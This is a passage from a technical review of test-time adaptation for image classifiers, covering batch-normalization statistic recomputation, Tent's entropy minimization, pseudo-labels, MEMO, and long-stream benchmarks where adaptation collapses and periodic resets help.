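The foggy channel has a squared distance of (4 + 1)/1 = 5. Within each family of corruptions, the average distance over the layers of ResNet-50 rose almost linearly with the error rate. The relationship also held for the adapted model's errors, so correcting the mean and variance does not undo all the damage.

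This suggests a way to estimate a model's error on a new corruption without labels. Schneider and colleagues fitted a line to the one extra corruption in each family and used it to predict the unadapted model's error on the family's other corruptions. The predictions were off by 6 to 11 points on average, and in every family the average prediction was too low. For weather, the predicted error was 42.9% and the true error was 53.9%. An operator could use the distance to detect that conditions have worsened, but error rates estimated from it would be too low.

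### An independent test and its failures

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, studied the same method at the same time. They started from the fact that servers already group incoming images into batches to use the hardware more efficiently, so computing the new statistics takes almost no extra computation. Their ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 60.28.

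In a smaller network, Nado and colleagues also found that corrupted images pushed many internal values outside the range seen in training when the model used its stored statistics. The network may not behave sensibly outside that range. Recomputing the statistics brought most of the values back into range, and the model's confidence matched its accuracy better. Updating only the last normalization layer made the model do worse than no update, so the statistics need to be updated throughout the network.

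On CIFAR-10-C, about 100 images were enough for nearly the full benefit. Nado and colleagues then computed the statistics from the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, which worked only slightly worse than recomputing them for every batch. The benefit therefore comes mostly from matching the statistics to the corruption rather than to the particular images in a batch. With fixed statistics, images in later batches, including malicious ones, also cannot affect each other's predictions.

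The method failed in two of their tests. On ImageNet-V2, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.02% to 58.32%. ImageNet-V2 contains ordinary photographs with no corruption to correct, so the method replaced good statistics with rougher estimates. Schneider and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy on this dataset disappears as batches grow, which supports this explanation.

The other failure was with Noisy Student, a model whose training drew on a collection of 300 million images. Recomputing the statistics made it less accurate on ImageNet-C. Nado and colleagues suspect that the collection already contained many images resembling the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics worked better than the new ones. Schneider and colleagues also found that recomputing the statistics gave no gain in models pretrained on billions of Instagram photographs.

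### Batches with one class, few images or mixed corruptions

The method treats everything the images in a batch share as an effect of the corruption. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of batch that lead to wrong statistics: those dominated by a few classes, those with very few images, and those with several corruptions.

Suppose a channel responds to white fur, with a mean of 0 over ordinary photographs and 2 over photographs of arctic hares. In a batch of only hares, subtracting the batch mean of 2 centers the channel on 0, as if there were no white fur, and the network loses the evidence it needs to recognize a hare. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, measured this effect with a ResNet-18 at severity 5, in batches of 64. The table gives the percentage of images the model misclassified.

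| Test set | Unadapted | Batch statistics, shuffled images | Batch statistics, similar classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 42.3 | 21.6 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 66.6 | 46.6 | 65.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 86.1 | 76.0 | 96.9 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the same method either halved the error or raised it by 31 points, depending only on the order of the images. Schneider and colleagues knew of the problem and told users to shuffle the test images. Researchers can do this with a complete dataset, but a deployed model that processes camera images as they arrive cannot.

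Gong and colleagues also tested driving footage with simulated rain, keeping the frames in their natural order. Recomputing batch statistics raised the model's error from 12.3% to 35.4%. This seriously weakens the argument from shared corruption. Consecutive frames from a car share their weather, but they also share their contents, such as other cars on a highway, and the method cannot separate the two.

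Larger batches help only if they bring in more classes. Gong and colleagues found that larger batches reduced the harm in a stream where the classes changed fairly often. But the 2023 paper on TTN, another adaptation method, sorted CIFAR-10-C completely by class, so that most batches held a single class whatever their size, and found that error was higher with larger batches.

One fix is to rely less on the current batch's statistics. Gong and colleagues keep the stored statistics for each image unless the image's own statistics differ from them by more than chance would explain. They then update the stored values from a small memory of past images, balanced across the predicted classes. This cut the error on the class-grouped CIFAR-10-C stream to 21.1%, but their normalization layer must be present during training, so it can't simply be added to an existing model. *Towards Real-World Test-Time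 Adaptation* (2023) instead keeps separate running statistics for each class, so that a common class cannot dominate the overall statistics. Without labels, it has to rely on the model's predicted classes.

Statistics computed from only a few images are noisy. If we again count each image as one independent value, and the foggy channel has a standard deviation of 2, the average of four images typically misses the true mean by 1, half the shift the method is meant to correct. With 64 images, the typical error is 0.25. The variance computed from four images is also too low, at 3 on average instead of 4. These errors matter little for moderate batches. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, accuracy on six corruptions was 82.3% with batches of 32 and 83.6% with batches of 512, compared with 68.5% for the unadapted model. Schneider and colleagues also report that a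 running average over past images comes close to full adaptation even when images arrive one at a time. However, a running average works only while the corruption lasts, and old images need to be discarded when conditions change.

Mixing corruptions in a batch causes an error that adding more images does not remove. If half of the images are clean and half are foggy, with the channel statistics from the earlier example, the batch mean is 1. The variance is 3.5, of which 2.5 is the average variance within the two halves and 1 comes from the distance between their means. After normalization, the foggy images are centered on about 0.53 and the clean ones on about −0.53. The fog is only partly corrected, and the clean images, which the stored statistics fitted exactly, are now off-center too.

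To test this, Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together. Adaptation then reduced ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, so almost all of the benefit had depended on sorting the images by corruption. Nado and colleagues, however, found that with up to 19 kinds of corruption in the stream, new statistics still gave better-calibrated confidence than the stored ones. These results suggest that adapting on mixed batches need not do harm on average, but that an operator should not count on it to improve accuracy.

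Schneider and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ObjectNet, whose photographs differ from ImageNet in varied ways, showing objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Adaptation lowered the error only from 78.2% to 76.0%, while a group normalization model had an error of 70.8% without adaptation. On the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, adaptation lowered the error from 63.8% to 59.9%, compared with 61.2% for group normalization.

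### Current use, and models without batch normalization

More elaborate methods still commonly use batch statistics. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) works with CoTTA, which computes its statistics from the current batch, and with RoTTA and AdaContrast, which use running averages. Fixing the statistics at their training values instead lowered overall accuracy. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) notes that researchers commonly use batches of 200 on the CIFAR benchmarks, and calls dependence on batch size unrealistic for deployed systems.

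Many newer vision models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and usually have no batch normalization. Methods that replace batch normalization statistics therefore cannot be applied to them directly, as *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) points out. Transformers typically use layer normalization, which computes new statistics for each input and stores none that could become outdated. *AcTTA* (2026) argues that this also makes transformers less sensitive to a shift that affects all images alike.

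Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, extended the idea to such models. Before deployment, their method runs 10,000 training images through the network and records the percentiles of each channel's values after normalization. During use, it computes the same percentiles for the incoming batch and maps each value to its counterpart, so that a value at the batch's 70th percentile becomes the 70th percentile from training. Matching the mean and variance can only shift and stretch a distribution, whereas matching percentiles can also correct its shape. These are their accuracies on ImageNet-C at severity 3, averaged over 19 corruptions with batches of 128:

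| Model | Unadapted | Batch mean and variance | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 41.6% | 53.1% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 55.7% | Not applicable | 58.1% |
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet only | 49.7% | Not applicable | 52.7% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained on a larger set | 60.0% | Not applicable | 63.8% |

Most of the improvement for the batch normalization model comes from the mean and variance alone, and percentiles add 1.3 points. The gains for the other models are smaller and less consistent. Under Gaussian noise, for instance, the group normalization model's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 50.9%. Since the percentiles come from the batch, a batch containing only hares should cause errors with this method too.

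The group normalization model was also more accurate without adaptation (55.7%) than the batch normalization model was with it (53.1%). Schneider and colleagues had found the reverse, but they trained their own group normalization models, while Mehrbod and colleagues downloaded theirs, so the training recipe may explain the difference. Either way, a developer who expects batches that mix corruptions or contain a single class has good reason to try a network without batch normalization before adapting one that has it.

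## Tent: adapting by making predictions more confident

Recomputing the statistics doesn't change a network's learned parameters. To improve those parameters, a method must measure how wrong the predictions are, but a deployed model receives no labels to check them against. Tent, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the model's uncertainty as the measure instead. It recomputes the statistics from each batch, then adjusts some of the parameters to make the predictions more confident.

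### Entropy as a substitute for labels

A classifier gives each class c a probability p_c. The entropy of its prediction measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is 0 when one class has a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely (2.3 nats for 10 classes, 6.9 for 1,000).

Wang and colleagues chose to minimize entropy because of two patterns they saw on CIFAR-100-C. Confident predictions were more often right, and stronger corruption raised both the entropy and the loss, the penalty that training with labels would minimize. These patterns do not guarantee that lowering entropy will also reduce errors. After adaptation, both entropy and loss had fallen in most of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, but the two changes were only weakly related, with a rank correlation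 of 0.22.

The formula contains no label, so it rewards confidence in wrong answers too. Suppose a model choosing between two classes moves from probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1:

| | At 0.7/0.3 | At 0.9/0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Loss if the favored class is right | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Loss if the favored class is wrong | 1.20 | 2.30 |

Entropy falls by the same amount in both cases, while the loss nearly doubles if the favored class is wrong. The predicted class stays the same, so this change alone corrects no mistakes. Tent can correct mistakes only because all images share the same parameters. A change that makes the model more confident about most images may change the prediction for another image whose two leading classes were close. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found that adapting on one set of corrupted images improved results on a separate set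 almost exactly as much as adapting on that set directly.

Sharing the parameters across images also makes it harder to minimize entropy trivially. With a single image, the model could reach zero entropy by giving all the probability to the class that was already most probable, so Wang and colleagues minimize entropy over a whole batch.

### What happens to each batch

Tent discards the stored training statistics and processes each batch as follows:

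1. Each batch normalization layer computes its mean and variance from the batch.
2. The model outputs its predictions.
3. Tent averages the entropy of these predictions and computes how it would change with each layer's scale γ and shift β.
4. It takes one gradient step, a small change in the direction that lowers entropy: γ becomes γ − η ∂H/∂γ, and β changes in the same way. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

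The new statistics affect the current batch, but the gradient step comes after the predictions and affects only later batches. The first batch in a stream therefore benefits only from the new statistics. Running the batch through the network again would let the step affect the current batch too, but Wang and colleagues skip this by default to save time. Test-time poisoning can exploit either the new statistics or the gradient step.

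The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters instead, the adapted model was never better than the unadapted one. Updating only the last layer improved accuracy at first, but accuracy then declined.

Tent's gradient steps help mostly by accumulating over many batches. In *MEMO*, Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) ran Tent on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 in batches of 64. The mCE was 54.4 when the model kept its changes from batch to batch and 64.7 when they reset it after every batch. Schneider and colleagues had reached about 63 using statistics from 64 images and no gradient steps. A single step therefore adds little or nothing, but hundreds in a row help a lot if later images resemble earlier ones.

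### Results on corrupted images

Tent set a record on ImageNet-C when it appeared. These are the errors Wang and colleagues reported for ResNet-50, averaged over all corruptions and severities:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| AugMix training | 51.7% |
| Training with adversarial noise (ANT) | 50.2% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 49.9% |
| ANT plus stylized images | 47.4% |
| Tent, predicting as images arrive | 44.0% |
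| Tent, adapting first and predicting afterwards | 42.3% |

Tent beat ANT on every type of corruption except noise, which ANT trains for. ImageNet-C's layout suits methods that adapt, which gives Tent one advantage in this comparison. Tent can also be combined with special training. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 trained with two kinds of strong augmentation, the model's mCE fell from 53.6 to 43.5.

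At severity 5, Tent reduced the error from 40.8% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10-C and from 67.2% to 37.3% on CIFAR-100-C. Recomputing the statistics alone reduced the error to 17.3% and 42.6%, which is most of the improvement. On both datasets, the model adapted to the test images before making its final predictions.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* found a smaller gain from the gradient steps. Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 was 81.4%, less than two points higher than with new statistics alone. Larger batches steadily improved the statistics-only method but not Tent, possibly because Tent then takes fewer gradient steps for the same number of images.

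### The failure on house numbers

Tent can also make a model worse. When Wang and colleagues adapted a model trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) to photographs of house numbers (SVHN), Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while domain adaptation methods that also used the labeled training data lowered it. In the opposite direction, from SVHN to MNIST, Tent reduced the error from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass through the test images and to 8.2% after ten.

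The model first trained on handwritten digits misclassified seven in ten house numbers, so making it more confident mostly reinforced its mistakes. Tent lacked the check that the labeled digits gave the other methods. A model can become more confident while becoming less accurate, so an operator watching only its confidence could have mistaken this failure for success.

Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, showed that runs with similar final entropy can differ widely in accuracy. They ran DeYO, a later entropy-based method, five times on images with severe zoom blur, changing only the random seed. Final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy ranked fourth in accuracy. These runs adapted to one image at a time, which is especially unstable, so the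 spread may be smaller with ordinary batches.

However, Tent can still help a model that starts with a high error rate. In *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, Ma, Li and Xiang (2025) applied Tent to a ResNet-50 that classified only 31.5% of corrupted ImageNet images correctly, and its accuracy rose to 40.0%. Tent's success must therefore depend on more than the number of initial mistakes.

### Why minimizing entropy works, and when it stops working

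Most methods for adapting to changing conditions are still based on entropy, according to the 2026 survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*. The original explanation for why minimizing entropy helps was that confident predictions are usually right and can therefore guide the rest. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this by removing images that the model already classified correctly from the adaptation data. They used Tent to adapt a model to images with moderate Gaussian noise, then measured its accuracy on other images with the same noise. Accuracy rose by 12.4 points when Tent used all the images and by 10.5 points when it used only those the model initially got wrong. The gain was still 7.9 points when they removed every image whose correct label was among the model's top ten guesses.

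Tent therefore doesn't need to be given correct answers. Press and colleagues explain its success through embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each image just before its final layer. Minimizing entropy pulls similar embeddings into tighter clusters. This helps as long as the clusters stay close to the embeddings of training images of the same class, because those are what the final layer learned to classify.

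They followed the process for 50,000 steps and found two phases. In the first, the clusters tightened near the training images and accuracy rose. In the second, the clusters kept tightening but drifted away from the training images, and accuracy fell as they drifted farther (a correlation of −0.79). The turning point depends on the data. A standard ImageNet-C test with batches of 64 takes only about 780 steps per corruption and severity, so it can end before accuracy starts to fall.

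Press and colleagues also used this process to estimate accuracy without labels. If adaptation changes many of a model's predictions, especially confident ones, the model probably clustered the images poorly and had low accuracy before adapting. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by an average of 5.75 points, compared with 8.17 for the best earlier method. In the worst case, they were off by 21.6 points. An operator could use them to spot a large drop in accuracy, but not a drop of a few points.

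Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace failures to the predictions the model makes before it adapts. A distribution shift can push the embeddings of several classes into the region that the final layer assigns to just one of them. Tent does not change the final layer, so it tightens the merged cluster instead of separating it. They compared how often models predicted a class before and after minimizing entropy:

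| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, fog at severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Both tissue rows come from a model trained at a third hospital. Nielen and colleagues conclude that minimizing entropy amplifies an existing skew until the model gives nearly every image the same label, an extreme case of collapse. In the first row, however, a moderate skew almost disappeared. The method seems to correct small skews and worsen large ones, but three cases are too few to determine at what size the effect reverses.

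An operator needs no labels to measure how often a model predicts each class. A strong skew before adaptation is a reason not to use Tent, but only if the operator knows roughly what mix of classes to expect. Otherwise the skew might be correct, for example if a wildlife camera photographs mostly deer.

*ZeroSiam* (2025) describes a related shortcut, in which the model lowers entropy by pushing every output toward one dominant class. In another shortcut, the model enlarges all of its raw class scores, called logits. Doubling two logits from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the first class's probability from 0.73 to 0.88, although the model has learned nothing about the image. Press and colleagues doubt that this second shortcut matters much in test-time adaptation, because the final layer stays fixed. However, larger scaling factors in earlier layers could still enlarge the logits.

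Another weakness comes from the formula itself. The gradient disappears as a prediction approaches certainty, so the model learns little from the images it is most confident about, even though its predictions for them are usually the most reliable. Ma and colleagues, who identified this problem, changed the objective to give these images more weight and to counteract the model's tendency to predict some classes too often. Their ResNet-50 reached 44.8% accuracy with the new objective, compared with 40.0% with Tent. The new version also worked across a range of learning rates ten times wider. Sensitivity to such settings may help explain why Nielen and colleagues, who started from almost the same accuracy (31.4%), gained only 0.8 points with Tent.

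### Pseudo-labels

An older approach treats the model's predictions as labels. Rusak and colleagues describe it with two copies of a model, a teacher that supplies the labels and a student that learns from them. The student can learn either the teacher's top class as if it were certain (hard pseudo-labels) or the teacher's full set of probabilities (soft pseudo-labels). Minimizing entropy is the same as using soft pseudo-labels with a teacher that is always identical to the student.

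Hard labels and entropy emphasize different images. In the two-class case, the strength of each method's pull can be measured by how quickly its loss changes with the gap between the two logits:

| Probability of the favored class | Pull from entropy | Pull from a hard pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Training on a hard pseudo-label changes the model most when its prediction is barely better than a guess, so pseudo-label methods usually accept only predictions above a confidence threshold. Minimizing entropy has little effect on such predictions, even without a threshold. In Wang and colleagues' tests, pseudo-labels with a tuned threshold gave 15.7% error on CIFAR-10-C and 41.2% on CIFAR-100-C, slightly worse than Tent on both.

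A theoretical result also favors soft labels. *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Wibisono, 2022) studies a simplified problem with two classes, normally distributed data and a squared-error loss. It proves that learning from one kind of soft label comes arbitrarily close to the best classifier, while learning from hard labels does not.

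On large datasets, though, Rusak and colleagues got better results from hard labels than from entropy once they changed the loss. The ordinary loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label. They used (1 − p^q)/q instead, with q between 0 and 1. When p is 0.1, the ordinary loss has a slope of −10, while the new one with q = 0.5 has a slope of about −3. A label to which the student gives a low probability, and which may be wrong, therefore has less influence.

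### Test-time training and its rotation task

Test-time training trains the network to predict how an image has been rotated, rather than relying on the model's confidence. Unlike Tent, it updates the network before classifying the image, so each image is classified using its own update.

Learning to recognize rotation better helps only if the same change also improves classification. For simple (convex) models, Sun and colleagues proved that a small enough step on the rotation task lowers the classification loss whenever the gradients of the two losses point in broadly the same direction. They also measured how well the gradients agreed in a real network on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. This agreement correlated closely with the improvement in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.93 for the version that resets after each image and 0.89 for the version that keeps its changes.

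On video frames, test-time training raised accuracy from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships and from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs, compared with a model trained on both tasks but kept frozen. It made no difference on airplanes, where the rotation task was uninformative. Many of those frames had black borders that revealed the rotation, and an airplane in an empty sky often looks plausible at any angle.

The same condition applies to Tent in the two-class example. The entropy gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the true loss when the model favors the right class, and in the opposite direction when it favors the wrong one. Rotation labels are always correct, but they can be irrelevant to the main task, and the developer must choose the self-supervised task before training the network.

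### MEMO: adapting to a single image

Zhang and colleagues designed MEMO for a model that receives one image at a time and has no special training. It makes altered copies of the image, averages the model's predictions for them, and takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of that average. It then classifies the original image and discards the changes to the model.

Averaging the predictions before computing entropy rewards agreement as well as confidence. Suppose the model gives two copies of an image probabilities of 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9. Each prediction has a low entropy of 0.33, but their average is 0.5/0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two classes. To lower it much, the model has to give the copies more similar predictions.

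The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Learning signal | What changes | When the learning step takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | None | Means and variances | No learning step |
| Tent | Entropy over a batch | Means, variances, scales and shifts | From the next batch |
| Test-time training | Rotation of the image | Early layers | On the current image |
| MEMO | Entropy of the average over altered copies | All parameters | On the current image |

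On ImageNet-C, MEMO lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.9. Most of this gain came from using the image's own normalization statistics, a part of MEMO that lowered mCE to 71.4 by itself. Tent did much better, at 54.4, because it could learn from the whole stream. But MEMO did better than Tent on a small vision transformer built for robustness, where mCE was 49.4 without adaptation, 46.8 with Tent and 40.6 with MEMO.

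MEMO also helped on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs with no shared corruption. It lowered the transformer's error from 73.9% to 69.8%, while Tent raised it to 82.1%. A method that learns from each image separately has the advantage when the images have little in common. But MEMO has to reset the model after each image. In early trials where the model kept its changes, it tended to end up giving every image the same label with complete confidence.

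MEMO does not rely on assumptions about the other images in the stream, but it is slow. With 64 copies, it took about 0.97 seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 0.025 seconds for adjusting the statistics to a single image. Using only four copies cut MEMO's time to 0.10 seconds and kept a substantial part of the benefit.

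## Continually changing corruptions: adaptation over long streams

Tent's gains build up over many gradient steps, and its mistakes can too. The usual ImageNet-C test hides this because it restores the original model before each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, which erases any accumulated damage. In deployment, there is no signal that fog has changed to rain, so the model cannot be reset at each change.

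Researchers first tried to close this gap by joining the 15 corruptions at severity 5 into one stream of 750,000 images, without resets. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) argued that this stream was still too short, and showed that one method that looked stable on it failed later. The corruptions also differ so much in difficulty that accuracy can drop either because the model is failing or because the images are harder. Finally, the stream changes abruptly from one corruption to the next, whereas real changes such as nightfall or dust gathering on a lens are gradual.

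### The benchmark

Their replacement, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), has 7.5 million images per run, or about 117,000 steps with batches of 64. Every image has two ImageNet-C corruptions, applied one after the other. Press and colleagues divided the severity scale from 0 to 5 into steps of 0.25, so that one corruption can fade while another grows. A run might begin with motion blur alone. At each step, the program either lowers the blur by 0.25 or raises the next corruption, say Gaussian noise, by 0.25. Once the blur reaches 0, the noise starts to fade as a third corruption grows.

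To hold the difficulty constant, they first measured how hard each mixture of corruptions is. They ran an unadapted ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs under all 210 ordered pairs of corruptions and all 441 combinations of severities, or 463 million corrupted images. For each change from one corruption to another, the program picks the sequence of severities that keeps this network's accuracy closest to a target. If an adapting model then loses accuracy, the cause is very likely the adaptation and not the images.

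The targets are 34% for the easy version, 17% for the medium and 2% for the hard. The stream stays at each step for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, and each of these three speeds is run with three random orders of corruptions, making nine runs per difficulty. A change from one corruption to the next takes between 11 and 36 steps in the easy version and 41 in the hard one, so it can last from 11,000 to 205,000 images. Each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set appears about 150 times per run, but with a new crop and usually different damage.

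### The 2023 results

Press and colleagues tested ResNet-50 with batches of 64. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over whole runs:

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
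| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

They tested seven published methods that learn during use, and six of them collapsed on at least one difficulty level, meaning they ended up less accurate than the source model. CoTTA and ETA had both beaten the source model on the shorter stream. Recomputing the statistics never caused a collapse, because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next.

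RDumb runs ETA but restores the original parameters every 1,000 steps. Press and colleagues proposed it as a minimal baseline, yet it is the best method in every column, ahead of methods with more elaborate safeguards.

EATA was the only one of the seven methods that did not collapse on ResNet-50, but it failed on a vision transformer. On the joined ImageNet-C stream, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 40.1% to 44.4%. On medium CCC, however, EATA lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 38.5%, while RDumb raised it to 50.2%. Strengthening EATA's safeguard, a penalty on changes to the parameters, reduced accuracy further, to 27.8% with 1.5 times the penalty and 16.5% with twice the penalty.

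EATA slightly outperformed RDumb on two of the nine networks tested on medium CCC, and on hard CCC, RDumb lowered a Swin transformer's score from 9.3% to 8.0%. The comparison may be slightly unfair to EATA. Its official code uses clean ImageNet images to decide which parameters to protect, but Press and colleagues used the first 2,000 images of the stream because they held that a test-time method should not have access to training-like data.

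### How confident errors feed on themselves

Collapse can start from a handful of mistakes:

1. In some batch, a few predictions are wrong but fairly confident, and the gradient step makes the model more confident in these too.
2. The step changes scales and shifts that all images share. Other images therefore also move toward the wrongly favored class, and a few borderline ones cross over.
3. In the next batch the favored class receives more predictions, with higher confidence, and the next step pushes further in the same direction.
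4. No label ever contradicts the drift. When the corruption changes, the model meets the new one with its predictions already skewed.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* describes the process by splitting each update into two parts. Let d be the step that correct labels would have produced and ε the error added by wrong ones. After n steps, the parameters are:

θ_n = θ_0 + Σ d_i + Σ ε_i

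Adaptation errors do not partly cancel out as independent random errors would, because a model altered by earlier errors produces worse labels for later steps. Restoring the initial parameters θ_0 removes the accumulated errors, but also the useful adaptation.

Press and colleagues reproduced collapse in a tiny model with two classes, one normalization layer and one linear layer. The data varied mainly in two directions, one that separated the classes and another that carried mostly noise. With moderate noise, accuracy settled at a high level as the model minimized entropy. With stronger noise, accuracy rose at first and then fell, because stretching the data along the noisy direction also produces confident predictions. The data did not change during the experiment, so collapse does not require a changing stream. *The Entropy Enigma*, a later paper with the same first author, found the same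 rise and fall in accuracy in full-size networks.

The tiny model's parameters also kept growing. So did those of a real ResNet-50, but its growth became visible only after accuracy had fallen, so an alarm based on parameter size would come too late. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, instead measure how far a batch's average prediction concentrates on a few classes. On hard CCC, this measure had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. It needs no labels, but a batch whose true classes are skewed could also trigger a false alarm.

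### Filters, penalties, teachers and resets

EATA tries to prevent harmful updates. On ImageNet, it skips images whose prediction entropy H exceeds 2.76 nats, 40% of the maximum. It also skips images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones, so that a common class cannot dominate. It weights the remaining images by e^(2.76 − H), so an image with an entropy of 0.5 gets about seven times the weight of one at 2.5. It also penalizes the squared distance of each parameter from its original value, most heavily for the parameters that matter most to the model's predictions.

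ETA is EATA without the penalty, so the table shows what each part contributes. ETA was two points ahead on the joined stream, but on medium CCC its accuracy fell to 1.1% while EATA's held at 35.4%. The penalty slowed adaptation but, at least on ResNet-50, it stopped errors from building up, which filtering alone did not do. A short test is also a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be. When Press and colleagues tuned it on a stream of ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions, the best setting was 20 times weaker than the standard one. The weaker setting raised accuracy on the joined stream from 41.8% to 46.7% but lowered it on hard CCC from 8.7% to 3.8%.

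*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* introduces CoTTA, which uses a teacher and a student, as pseudo-label methods do. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. After each step, CoTTA adds 99.9% of the teacher's old weights to 0.1% of the student's new ones. When the source model is unsure about an image, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 altered copies of it.

Averaging the teacher's weights smooths out single errors but only delays their accumulation. The original model's direct share of those weights after n steps is 0.999^n, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. CoTTA therefore also gives each student weight a 0.1% chance per step of being reset to its original value, so a given weight resets about once in 1,000 steps, the same interval as in RDumb. But RDumb resets all the weights at once, whereas CoTTA resets only about 0.1%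 of them at each step, while the others still carry the errors. This may be why only CoTTA collapsed on ResNet-50, although the two methods also learn from different signals.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* describes SAR, a 2023 method that combines a filter like EATA's with a different update step. SAR finds the small parameter change that would raise entropy most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the actual parameters. This favors flat minima, where entropy stays low even if the parameters shift a little, so one bad batch should do less damage. If the loss drops very low, which suggests that the model has become highly confident in all its predictions, SAR restores an earlier state.

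ROID mixes a share of the original weights back into the model after every update. It gives more weight to images with certain and varied predictions, and it replaces entropy with a loss whose gradient does not vanish as a prediction approaches certainty. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that ROID raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on medium CCC from 25.7% to 45.8%. However, the runs it describes used only 50,000 images, far too few to rule out collapse.

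Periodic resets work because the model relearns quickly. In Press and colleagues' tests on single corruptions, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. With resets every 1,000 steps, the model therefore predicts poorly only for a short time after each one. On the four extra corruptions, accuracy was similar with resets every 1,000 steps (46.7%) and every 2,000 steps (46.4%), but dropped to 42.1% with resets every 125 steps.

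Lim and colleagues object that a fixed reset schedule does not respond to the actual risk and discards useful learning. Their method resets when predictions become more concentrated than their running average. It restores only the layers nearest the output, extending to earlier layers when the concentration is worse. It then pulls parameters that mattered for earlier images back toward their accumulated values. They report a 44% improvement over the previous best method on hard CCC, which must be a relative gain because accuracies there are so low.

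Penalties, mixing and resets all rely on the source model being worth returning to, but on hard CCC an unadapted ResNet-50 gets only about one image in a hundred right. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* weakens the pull toward the source model when that model's predictions have high entropy. Combined with Lim and colleagues' resets, this cut a ResNet-50's average error on CCC by about one point compared with ROID using the same resets. The method cannot detect when the source model is confidently wrong. In the same tests, adding Lim and colleagues' resets to ROID lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on hard CCC from 24.0% to 16.0%.

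### Single images, unbalanced classes and mixed corruptions

CCC varies the corruption but keeps the classes shuffled and the batches large. SAR's developers had also questioned those conditions. According to Shamsi and colleagues, the developers tested with one image at a time, a mix of classes that shifts over time, and several corruptions at once. All three distort batch normalization statistics, so Shamsi and colleagues ran these tests on networks with group or layer normalization, which do not need a batch.

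Learning from entropy remains risky even then. With one image per step, a single confident mistake determines the update. During a long run of one class, every update pushes the model toward predicting that class. When corruptions alternate, an update that helps with one may undo progress on another.

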